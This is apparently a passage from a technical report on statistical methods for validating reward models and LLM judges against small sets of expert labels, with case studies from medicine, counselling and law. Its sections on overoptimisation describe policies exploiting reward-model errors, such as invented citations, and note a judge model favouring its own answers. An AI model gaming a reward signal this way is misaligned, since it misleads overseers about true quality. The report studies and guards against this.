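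For 300 comparisons, ln M is 5.7 and its square root is 2.39. For 30,000, ln M is 10.3 and its square root is 3.21. A hundred times as many labels would therefore raise the attainable gain by 34% if the team also raised its divergence budget from 5.7 to 10.3 nats. With a budget of 5.7 nats or less, the formula gives no benefit from the extra labels.

This calculation assumes that every labelled answer is relevant to every new prompt. The full theory multiplies M by a share p, the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The value of p changes the results drastically:

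| Relevant share p | Extra gain from 30,000 comparisons instead of 300 | Divergence budget for 300 comparisons | Equivalent best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 5.7 nats | about 800 |
| 10% | 53% | 3.4 nats | about 80 |
| 1% | 128% | 1.1 nats | about 7 |

Nobody knows p for a real project, so the team can't use the law to decide whether to stop at the best of 7 answers or the best of 800. The theory also assumes that the answers' qualities are independent and normally distributed, and its precise results hold only when both ln(pM) and K are large.

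Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, one based on ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M), while for the larger reward models √(ln M) fitted better. The experiments are good evidence that gains grow slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

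Aouad and colleagues did not test reward models trained on as few as 300 comparisons. Their smallest training set had 600, with 300 from each of only two prompts, unlike the comparisons a specialist team would collect. They used gold scores, which a real team doesn't have, to find the best amount of optimisation for each reward model. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

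The law describes reward models trained on the M comparisons. The team's eight candidates were already trained on other data, and the 300 labels only help the team choose among them. The fitted constants also depend on the models, the prompts and the gold scorer, so the team can't use them to forecast its own gain.

### Answers unlike the labelled pairs

Optimisation pushes the policy towards answers with high scores, but an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimisation increasingly favours the answers that the reward model overrates most, even if the starting policy hardly ever writes them.

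If one answer in 1,000 invents a convincing citation, and the reward model scores these answers above all others, the team's 300 pairs (600 answers) have a 55% chance of including none of them. One or two such answers would barely affect the agreement rate. The highest-scoring of 16 answers would have an invented citation on only 1.6% of prompts, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 would have one on 63%. With reinforcement learning, a policy could invent citations in every answer at a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A budget of 1 nat would still allow them in about 22% of answers.

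A confidence interval from a separate test set doesn't protect against this problem, although a separate test set can correct the ordinary winner's curse. The interval covers only new pairs of the same kind as the labelled ones, and after optimisation the reward model scores a different kind of answer.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates the same problem outside language models. It simulates the assignment of refugees to cities, using a predictive model to find the assignments with the highest expected employment. By design, no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual model-based evaluation estimated employment gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that such false gains can occur even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, and when a second model, fitted to separate data,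 does the evaluation. For the same reason, a rising reward-model score isn't evidence that the team's policy has improved.

### Labelling the optimised policy's answers

The most direct check is to show experts pairs of answers to new prompts, one from the starting policy and one from the optimised policy, unlabelled and in random order. If the experts prefer the optimised policy's answer in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, just enough to show an improvement. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 195 pairs, and detecting one only slightly above 50% takes far more.

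The same labels also test the reward model. If policy training succeeds, the reward model will score the optimised policy's answer higher on nearly every pair. If the experts prefer that answer on only 60% of pairs, the reward model agrees with them about 60% of the time, well below the 77% the team started with.

The team should make this check at two or three points during training, because true quality can peak before the reward-model score does. If the score keeps rising while the experts' preference for the new answers stalls or falls, the team should go back to the earlier version. An expert can also read the 20 highest-scoring answers at each point. Answers that exploit a mistake in the reward model are most likely to show up there, although these 20 aren't a fair sample of all the answers.

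Limiting optimisation reduces the risk between checks. The team can choose a modest N or stop training early. Many developers instead subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the divergence. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The team can also use the fresh labels to update the reward model and then continue training. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the reinforcement-learning formula implies an extra gain of:

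β × d × ln k

The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived it but didn't test it. The first update helps most, since going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Each stage needs enough new labels to improve the reward model and separate ones to check the policy, so a team with a few hundred labels can't run many stages.

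## Methods that add model judgements to a small human sample

The team can afford only a few hundred expert labels, but a language model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply. A language model separate from the reward model under test could label a large pool of new pairs, and the team could use its 300 expert labels to correct that judge's bias. This gives a more precise estimate of the reward model's agreement rate with experts than the expert labels alone, though the gain is likely to be small in specialist fields. Unlike the tests for replacing a human rater, the correction doesn't require the judge to be as good as a person. The judge can also help choose which pairs the experts should label.

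### The prediction-powered estimate

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. Give each pair an expert score of 1 if the reward model picks the expert's choice and 0 if it doesn't, and a judge score of 1 if the reward model picks the judge's choice. The estimate of the reward model's agreement with experts is:

estimate = average judge score on unlabelled pairs + (average expert score − average judge score, both on labelled pairs)

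The first term is precise because the pool is large, but biased because the judge isn't an expert. The term in brackets measures that bias on the pairs that both the judge and an expert have judged. Adding it removes the bias however bad the judge is, provided the expert-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the pool.

Suppose the team had settled on its reward model before seeing any labels, so that the winner's curse plays no part. The 300 labelled pairs come out like this:

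| | Expert sides with the reward model | Expert sides against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sides with the reward model | 195 | 10 | 205 |
| Judge sides against it | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Total | 231 | 69 | 300 |

The experts agree with the reward model on 77% of these labelled pairs and the judge agrees with it on 68.3%, so the judge's rate is 8.7 points too low. On 6,000 unlabelled pairs, the judge agrees with the reward model 66% of the time. Adding the 8.7 points gives an estimate that experts would agree with the reward model on 74.7% of pairs.

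The variance of the combined estimate is the variance of the judge scores divided by 6,000, plus the variance of the difference between expert and judge scores divided by 300. This gives a standard error of 2.3 points, only slightly below the 2.4 points from the expert labels alone. The judge and the experts disagree on 46 of the 300 pairs, and these disagreements add noise to the correction.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, w:

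estimate = average expert score + w × (average judge score on unlabelled pairs − average judge score on labelled pairs)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimate. The best weight is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the judge scores and by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labelled pairs and N the number of unlabelled pairs. Here the best weight is 0.545, which gives an estimate of 75.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% margin of 3.7 points instead of 4.8.

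With a yes-or-no judge, grouping the pairs by whether the judge agrees with the reward model gives the same estimate. The reward model matches the expert on 95.1% of the labelled pairs where the judge agrees with it and on 37.9% of the others. The labelled sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of pairs from the first group than the pool does. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of all the pairs corrects for this and again gives 75.7%.

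### How many labels the judge is worth

With the best weight, the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between expert scores and judge scores:

effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

In the example ρ² is 0.40, so the 300 labels are worth about 485. More judge verdicts could raise that to at most 300 / 0.6, or 500. Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand unlabelled pairs. The labels are worth 409 with 600 pairs and 471 with 3,000.

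The team has to calculate ρ from the agree-or-disagree scores, as in the table. If it correlated the raw choices of answer A or B instead, the same 300 pairs would give a ρ² of about 0.48, which would make the forecast too optimistic.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses the formula to derive a planning rule that, with a large pool, the number of labels needed falls by about ρ² × 100%. The team could therefore match the precision of 300 ordinary labels with about 180. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reaches the same limit from the theory of missing data and shows how many model judgements can make up for having fewer human ratings. At a ρ² of 0.7, 65 human ratings among 2,000 model-judged items are as informative as 200 human ratings alone. With 100 human ratings, 400 model-judged items are enough.

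These formulas assume that the best weight is known, but in practice a team has to estimate it from the same few labels, so simulation is a useful check. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 judged items and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average and 1.36 at worst, against a theoretical maximum of 1.67. At a ρ² of 0.6, the multiplier was about 2.3. At 0.2, it could be as low as 1.06, and Arawjo advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

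A ρ² of 0.4 is hard to reach in a specialist field. The judge in the example matches the experts on 85% of pairs (254 of 300), while two of ClinAlign's physicians agreed on only about 70%. If a judge matched the team's experts 70% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the reward model's, ρ² would be 0.12 and the 300 labels would be worth about 340.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on any such correction for yes-or-no scores on randomly sampled items. If the judge's score matches the human score at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of human labels.

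For the team, the evaluated model is the reward model, and its score is how often it agrees with the experts. The theorem therefore applies to every judge that matches the experts on 50% to 77% of pairs. Such a judge is no better than the reward model, so it can at most double the effective number of human labels.

The limit is even tighter when the true rate is 77%. The table shows how many labels, to the nearest ten, 300 labels could be equivalent to with an unlimited pool.

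| Judge's agreement with the experts | All its mistakes are also the reward model's | Unrelated mistakes | No shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 300 | 390 | 460 |
| 85% | 420 | 500 | 590 |
| 90% | 600 | 680 | 760 |

In the top left cell, the judge and the reward model always pick the same answer, so the judge score is 1 on every pair and carries no information. A judge from the same model family as the reward model, or one trained on the same preference data, could agree with it almost as often.

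High agreement between a judge and the experts doesn't guarantee any gain from adding the judge's labels. Suppose the experts always prefer the safe answer, a reward model picks it on 95% of safety pairs, and the judge sides with the reward model on a random 95%. The judge then matches the experts on 90.5% of pairs, yet its verdicts on whether the reward model is right are uncorrelated with theirs. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

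Their experiments suggest that the limit is realistic. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 replaced the expert raters on MT-Bench, the gain came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, and Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate.

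A team can avoid this limit by using a judge that is clearly better than the model it evaluates. Such a judge may be too slow and expensive to serve as the reward model, because reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many answers. The team might therefore train against a small, cheap reward model and keep the better judge for evaluation. Dorner and colleagues also note that their limit doesn't hold where judging is much easier than doing the task.

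### An experiment with 100 to 500 preference labels

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often an older GPT-4 model beat other models, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. The GPT-4 model's actual win rate was 76.0% over 5,360 comparisons without ties. They ran 1,000 repetitions per setting, each time drawing 100 to 500 comparisons with human labels and another 1,000 or 2,000 without them.

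GPT-5.2 matched the human vote in 72% of these comparisons, but the correlation between its judgements and the votes was only 0.18. The square of that correlation is 0.03, so 300 human labels combined with the model's judgements would give about the same precision as 310 human labels alone. In practice, PPI++ improved only marginally on using just the human labels. The gain was far below a factor of two, which fits the theorem because 72% is below the 76% win rate.

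Xu and Sun's own version did better. It trains a classifier to predict from the text which comparisons the judge and people will agree on, and uses the judge's verdicts only for those. Applying this filter to both labelled and unlabelled comparisons avoids biasing the estimate. However, training the classifier requires comparisons with both human and judge verdicts, and a specialist team has few of those to spare.

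Even when the correction brings only a small gain, reporting the judge's uncorrected verdicts can bias the results. If a judge matches the experts on 85% of pairs, the uncorrected rate can be up to 15 points too high or too low, and the error can differ between reward models. Dorner and colleagues show that when a model is right wherever the judge is right, and on further items too, each extra correct answer lowers the score the judge gives it. Among several such models, the best gets the lowest score. In one of Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected yes-or-no verdicts found a false difference about 37% of the time, even though the judge's kappa with people was 0.81.

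### Comparing two candidates

A second judge can also sharpen a comparison between two reward models. Chen and colleagues show that the relevant correlation is then the one between differences: the expert's score for one candidate minus the score for the other, and the same for the judge. Both differences are zero when the candidates pick the same answer, so only discordant pairs count. If the judge picks the expert's choice on a share a of those pairs, and the candidates are close in quality, then approximately:

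ρ² = (2a − 1)²

Agreement of 85% on discordant pairs gives 0.49, 70% gives 0.16 and 60% gives 0.04. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point gap with 20% discordance took about 620 labels. The judge would cut this to about 320 labels at 85% agreement, 520 at 70% and 600 at 60%. The lower agreement rates are more realistic, because pairs on which two good reward models disagree are probably hard for a third model too.

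The earlier plan to send the experts only the discordant pairs saves more because it needs about 120 labels and no second judge. A judge with 85% agreement on those pairs would roughly halve the number of labels again.

### Stratified sampling

The choice of pairs matters for estimating an agreement rate too. Active learning chooses pairs that improve training, whereas here the aim is a precise measurement. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, or strata, and draws a set number of pairs from each. The overall rate is then:

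overall rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the pool × agreement rate in the stratum)

The natural strata for the team are the pairs where the judge agrees with the reward model (66% of the pool) and those where it doesn't (34%). The reward model is right about 95% of the time in the first stratum, so a few labels are enough to estimate that rate well, but its accuracy in the second is much less certain. The most efficient plan samples each stratum in proportion to its share of the pool times its standard deviation, which here means 139 labels from the first and 161 from the second. The 300 labels would then have an effective sample size of about 585, compared with 500 for a random sample with the correction.

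The experts would agree with the reward model on about 64% of these 300 pairs, because the sample contains so many contested ones. Multiplying each stratum's rate by its share of the pool and adding the results gives 75.7%. Without these weights, a team would understate its reward model's agreement rate by more than 11 points.

Published savings vary widely. In Kim's calculations, uneven allocation saved up to 12.9% of the human ratings when ρ² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues report much larger savings in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They measured how far language models' ratings of search results differ from people's, and grouped the results into strata by the model's rating. For Llama 3.1 8B on one news collection, the number of human labels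 fell from about 1,045 to 246. The largest saving, about 85%, came when they also used the model's probabilities. On another collection, strata based on the model's rating alone saved 12% to 29%.

These savings were for the average error. For Cohen's kappa, stratifying saved at most about 20%, and on the news collection it raised the number of labels needed for Mistral 7B from about 1,300 to 1,780. Over 85% of the items there fell into one stratum, while the kappa formula needed a fair number from every stratum. An agreement rate is an average, so it is easier to estimate this way than kappa.

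### Metric Match

*Metric Match* uses scores from several other language models to choose a small sample for people to label. These models score every item, and the method calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with theirs across the whole set. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to that value. People label only this subset, and the judge's correlation with their labels is the estimate. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier study by the same group (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues), compared seven ways of choosing the sample and found precision gains of up to 41% over random choice.

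*Metric Match* needed 32.5% fewer labels on average than random selection to reach the same error, across 75 combinations of judge and rating task and budgets of 5 to 50 labels. That figure is averaged over many repetitions, but a team selects its labels only once, and in single trials the method beat random selection only 53.8% of the time. It helped most with the smallest budgets, and at 50 labels the two were about even in single trials.

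The main results concern correlations on graded scales, such as the intraclass correlation, rather than agreement rates on preference pairs. A team could adapt the idea by choosing pairs to label so that the second judge agrees with the reward model exactly as often as in the pool. But this would remove the same chance variation that the prediction-powered correction removes afterwards, so the gain would be about the same and would depend on the same ρ². The method also assumes that the other models disagree with the judge in similar ways to people. Where they don't, it can do worse than random selection.

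### Pairs on which the candidates disagree most

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) select the answer pairs on which reward models disagree most. They ran ten reward models on answers to 1,000 prompts and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they took the ten answer pairs on which the two models' score differences were furthest apart. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer was better in each of the 450 cases.

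The ten models' rates of agreement with Claude ran from 24.9% to 91.6%, a far wider range than ordinary benchmarks show. Pairs on which two models disagree separate candidates well because nearly every verdict counts for one model and against the other. For the same reason, the rates are a poor measure of ordinary agreement. If exactly one of the two models is right on every pair, the ten rates must average 50% whether the models are excellent or poor, and here they averaged 49.9%.

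With random sampling from the discordant pairs, the team could estimate the winner's margin over all pairs by multiplying its margin in the sample by the share of all pairs that are discordant. Weighting can't correct a sample of only the most extreme cases, because every other pair had no chance of selection.

The selection may also favour reward models whose scores spread widely over the 0-to-1 scale. Such a model will produce many of the largest differences, so the selected pairs will compare its most confident choices with a rival's weak ones. The ranking also reflects Claude's preferences, which may differ from those of specialists. Extreme disagreements can help an expert find faults in two finalists, but a random sample of the pairs on which they disagree is a fairer way to choose between them.

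### Letting the judge abstain

A team could accept the model's verdict on pairs where the model is confident and send the rest to experts. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), by Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi, sets the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts' rate of agreement with people meets a chosen target.

The procedure uses a calibration set of human-labelled pairs. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on pairs above that threshold, and calculates an exact upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If the bound is within the allowed rate, it tries a slightly looser threshold. It stops the first time the bound exceeds the allowed rate. Because the order of the thresholds is fixed in advance, trying many of them doesn't require a Bonferroni correction.

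Suppose the team wants to be 95% sure that the model agrees with the experts at least 90% of the time on pairs above a threshold. If 150 of the team's 300 pairs lie above it, the model may disagree with the experts on at most eight of them, a measured agreement of at least 94.7%. Even if the model made no mistakes, the team would need at least 29 pairs above the threshold. A reward model that is right on 231 of the 300 pairs could meet the target on half of them only if its mistakes were concentrated in the other half, where it would agree with the experts about 59% of the time.

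The method therefore needs a good measure of confidence, but language models tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* shows the judge a few labelled examples from each of several annotators, one annotator at a time, and averages the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on one chat benchmark, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 to 9.5 points.

On pairs of summaries, a chain of three judges, with the cheapest tried first, gave these results:

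| Target agreement with people | Share of pairs judged |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 28.9% |

With the target set at 90% agreement, agreement on new pairs met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a GPT-4 judge whose threshold was set from the measured agreement, without the upper bound, it met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

The guarantee is an average over only the pairs the judge accepts, so it isn't an overall agreement rate, and agreement may be much lower on some kinds of accepted pair. Dorner and colleagues point out that abstaining can bias a comparison between models if the judge abstains more often on one model's answers than on another's.

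### When the corrections fail

All these methods become unreliable if the population changes. Suppose the team optimises a policy against its reward model and reuses the old correction on the new answers. Both the judge and the reward model favour answers with a new fault, such as convincing invented citations, so the judge agrees with the reward model on 85% of the new pairs, while the experts agree with it on only 60%. Adding the old correction of 8.7 points would give an estimate of 93.7%. The team needs fresh expert labels on the new answers to estimate the new bias, and a new calibration set for any abstention threshold.

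Shared mistakes only reduce the gain from the prediction-powered estimate, because the expert labels still reveal the bias. But a sample containing only pairs on which two candidates disagree will miss every mistake that both candidates make, however serious.

If a team tunes the judge on the labels meant to correct it, the judge will look more accurate on those pairs than on the pool, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning on separate data, and counts even editing the prompt after an informal look at the judge's mistakes as tuning. The method also does not remove the winner's curse if the team used the 300 labels to choose its reward model.

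With very few labels, the estimate of ρ² is unreliable. If 300 pairs give a ρ² of 0.40, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.48, but with 30 pairs it runs from about 0.12 to 0.65. Suppose a team wants the precision of 500 labels, and its pilot estimates ρ² at 0.65 when the true value is 0.40. Under the planning rule, the team would collect 175 labels and get the precision of only about 290. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value of ρ². If the true correlation is close to zero, errors in the estimated weight can make PPI++ slightly worse than using the labels alone, as happened in some of Xu and Sun's simulations.

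Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and its guidance recommends at least 30 for each condition. Even 60 labels can mislead. If the judge and the experts agree on all 60 safety pairs, the correction and its estimated error are both zero, just as the normal interval has no width after a perfect score. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs to the labelled set, one for each direction of judge error, and disclosing them in the report.

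## Reports from specialist projects

The evidence so far comes mostly from calculations and from experiments designed to test a method. Six published projects show how teams in oncology, counselling, hospital medicine, law and AI safety testing collect and use specialist labels. Where a project reports no interval or independent test, a rough calculation is often possible from its published counts.

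### A reward model that filtered 16,000 questions

In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test whether language models follow cancer guidelines. They took 55 decision trees from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network and had language models write patient histories that fit the paths through each tree. This produced 16,000 multiple-choice questions about the next step in a patient's care, and they wanted to keep only the good ones.

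Six experts scored 500 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, such as plausibility and whether the marked answer was correct. Li and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on these scores and used it to rate the other 15,500 questions. Four general-purpose language models scored the questions on five more criteria, covering language and structure. A question stayed in the benchmark if all ten scores were above 2 and their average was above 3, which left 7,747 questions.

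Scores on a fixed scale suit filtering, but the description of the reward model's training includes no results on held-out questions scored by experts. Each question also has only one score per criterion, so agreement between experts can't be measured. Four people reviewed 500 questions and reached over 96% agreement, but they were checking the general-purpose models' scores for language and structure, not the clinical reward model.

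The filter's mistakes end up in the benchmark. If it misjudged 15% of the sound questions and 15% of the unsound ones, about 1,250 of the 7,747 questions it kept would be unsound. Testing the filter on 100 held-out questions from the 500 that experts scored would have measured an error rate of that size to within about 7 percentage points.

### Three practitioners and 200 constructed pairs

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for reward models in cognitive behavioural therapy. The chosen answer in each pair is the counsellor's reply in a published, textbook or simulated case. The rejected answer comes from a language model instructed to introduce a subtle fault of a kind that clients complain about, such as not listening. The way each pair is made determines its label, so no expert has to choose between the answers.

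Three licensed practitioners checked these labels by independently picking the better answer in 200 random pairs, with no ties allowed. The table adds Wilson intervals to the published agreement rates.

| Practitioner | Agreed with the label | 95% interval | Pairs on which only this practitioner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 80.5–90.1% | 20 |
| Second | 92% | 87.4–95.0% | 8 |
| Third | 94% | 89.8–96.5% | 4 |

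The last column follows from two other published figures. All three practitioners made the same choice on 84% of pairs, and their majority matched the label on 96%. Together, they disagreed with the label 56 times. These figures are consistent only if all three rejected the label on about 8 pairs and exactly one rejected it on about 32.

The first practitioner's lower agreement rate is unlikely to be due to chance. In McNemar's test against the third practitioner, the split of 20 pairs to 4 gives a statistic of 10.7 and a p-value of about 0.001. The variation among the three practitioners also limits how well their 90.7% average predicts agreement with other practitioners. The choice of these three people adds a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.6 from the choice of pairs.

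The constructed label matched a practitioner's choice about as often as two practitioners agreed with each other, which was on 89% of pairs on average. All three practitioners rejected the label on 8 pairs, or 4% of the sample, with an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. If these are labelling mistakes, the benchmark's 6,948 pairs contain between about 140 and 530 of them, and small differences between reward models that score above 95% would mean little.

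The planted faults probably made agreement easier. ClinAlign's physicians, whose pairs had no planted faults, agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. A reward model that does well on this benchmark has learned to spot deliberately worsened replies, but that may not help it choose between two replies that were both meant to be good.

### Ready-made judges and unanimous clinicians

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about hospital patients. Clinicians then compared its answers with those of three other models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases, and two family doctors judged cases involving obesity. The team tested five ready-made judges on the pairs where both clinicians chose the same answer. The intervals in the table are based on totals of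 74 spine pairs and 133 obesity pairs, which are consistent with the percentages.

| Judge | Spine (95% interval) | Obesity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% (68–86) | 85.0% (78–90) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% (54–75) | 85.7% (79–91) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% (48–70) | 84.2% (77–89) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% (44–66) | 78.2% (70–84) |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% (33–55) | 69.2% (61–76) |

Nagar and colleagues conclude that no judge is best in both fields. In spine cases, MedGemma leads Qwen3 by 10 pairs. The published breakdown by opponent implies that the two differed on at most 20 pairs, so McNemar's statistic is at least 5.0. This exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84, although the threshold should be stricter when a comparison involves the best of five judges. In obesity cases, Qwen3 leads MedGemma by only one pair, so the results are weak evidence that their ranking really reverses between fields.

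The clinicians' own preferences reversed much more clearly. The two surgeons preferred the project's model to GPT-5 in all 24 pairs on which they agreed, while the two family doctors did so in only 10 of 27. A judge that always picked GPT-5's answer would score 0% on the surgeons' pairs and 63% on the family doctors' pairs. When GPT-5 acted as a judge, it picked its own answer in every spine pair.

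Length explains most of the surgeons' unanimous verdicts. They chose the longer answer in 78 of 79 pairs, so always picking the longer answer would beat the best judge by 20 points. The surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, but the project's model wrote about 8,300 characters per answer on the benchmark, which would take several minutes to read. Unless the timer missed most of the reading, these labels can't be used to test whether a judge recognises good clinical reasoning.

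Keeping only unanimous pairs also raises the judges' measured agreement with the doctors. The two family doctors chose the same answer on 136 pairs and opposite answers on 156, which the project dropped. On a dropped pair, any judge that picks an answer matches exactly one of the two doctors. With those pairs included, Qwen3's average agreement with a single family doctor would fall from 85.7% to about 67%, and no judge's average could exceed about 73%.

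The dropped pairs help explain the disagreement. When GPT-5 was the opponent, the family doctors made the same choice on 27 pairs and opposite choices on 69. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 48. Most likely, one doctor usually preferred the project's model and the other usually preferred GPT-5. If so, the published win rate of 48.0% looks like a draw but doesn't reflect either doctor's preferences.

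The same clinicians agreed much more when they marked whether an answer met individual criteria in a rubric. Kappa was 0.75 for the surgeons and 0.66 for the family doctors, compared with close to zero for both pairs on whole-answer preferences. The surgeons' low kappa on preferences partly reflects how one-sided their choices were, but the family doctors really did disagree. A team whose experts can't agree on which answer is better may still be able to collect reliable labels on narrower questions.

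Clinicians preferred the optimised policy to the model it started from in 89.5% of spine comparisons (interval 82% to 94%) and 62.7% of obesity comparisons (56% to 69%). Their written comments revealed a fault that no win rate would show. In 14 cases, one family doctor found that the optimised policy described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies.

### Preference votes and harm

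In August 2026, Elhassan and colleagues published clinicians' votes and safety scores on answers from 13 language models. The clinicians didn't know which model wrote each answer. They scored safety from −2 to +2, where −1 or −2 means a clinically significant failure. The researchers didn't train a reward model, so their study tests the labels that such a model would learn from.

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, one of the least preferred, failed in 6.8%. Across the 12 models with published figures, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, but with so few models the interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. The models also answered different mixes of questions, and some answered more of the difficult image-based ones. The ranking therefore isn't enough to determine whether clinicians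 prefer safer models.

The individual votes are better evidence. Elhassan and colleagues had enough scores for 5,168 of them to test what predicts a clinician's choice. They measured this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when a model predicts no better than guessing and 1 when it predicts perfectly. The pseudo-R² was 0.55 using accuracy and harmlessness scores, 0.59 using length, clarity and completeness, and 0.73 using all the features together.

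These figures support a milder conclusion than the study's title, which calls preference a poor proxy for clinical safety. Votes and safety scores are closely related, and the two sets of features overlap heavily. Completeness can also be a matter of safety, since an incomplete answer may omit a warning. But the relationship between votes and scores may be weaker than it looks, because the same clinician gave both and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

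A reward model could match the votes and still fail to detect harm, because a vote only compares two answers and both may be harmful. When answers interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs) were assessed, 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If failures were independent, both answers would fail in 81% of pairs, so a reward model could match every vote and still score a failing answer higher at least 81% of the time.

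Serious harm can also be too rare to affect the agreement rate much. Suppose that in 6 of the team's 300 pairs, one answer is dangerous and the other is safe. A reward model that picked the dangerous answer in all six would still reach 77% agreement if it got 231 of the other 294 right. If clear, complete writing predicts most votes, a reward model can reach a high agreement rate by rewarding only that.

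The proposed remedy reverses a vote when the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This affects at most about 6% of votes and does nothing when both answers are dangerous. To catch those cases, a team needs a separate pass-or-fail safety label for each answer, and enough labels to estimate how often answers fail. None of the 41 general surgery answers failed, and the study calls the specialty a safe haven, but if those answers are independent, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

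### Legal labels from language-model judges

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to avoid the cost of expert labelling. They wanted reward models that prefer legal answers supported by the supplied documents, and refusals when the documents are insufficient. They started from 100 expert-written questions, with reference answers, on criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

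Four language models answered each question with six different sets of documents, three of which lacked the passage needed to answer it. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the 2,400 answers, none of which a lawyer judged, and a fixed rule turned its labels into 1,220 preference pairs.

Three other language models then labelled the same answers, and the preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs. The labels therefore depend little on which model produced them. Lawyers might still disagree with them, because all the models could misread a rule in the same way. The reference answers reduce that risk, but Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models can't replace validation by legal experts.

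The judges also agreed less on the pairs where legal expertise matters more. In 957 pairs, the label depends only on whether each answer attempted the question or declined it, and 99.8% of these kept their direction. The other 263 pairs depend on whether the answer is faithful to the documents, correct or complete. By subtraction, about 164 of these, or 62%, kept their direction. Most of the rest must have become ties, since only 15 pairs in the whole set reversed. At the 1.92 minutes per preference that Yang and colleagues measured, a lawyer could check all 263 in a little over eight hours, though reading the documents would take extra time.

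Training raised the accuracy of the best reward model from 59.3% to 84.9%. The published interval for one training run is 80.4% to 88.7%, but it assumes that the 280 pairs are independent, and they come from only about 20 questions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same question, they would be equivalent to about 57 independent pairs, and the margin would be about 9 points instead of 4. Only 156 of the 280 are test pairs, and the other 124 are development pairs. Of the test pairs, 138 concern attempting or declining and only 4 depend on legal correctness, so the result mostly measures how well the reward model identifies when an answer should decline.

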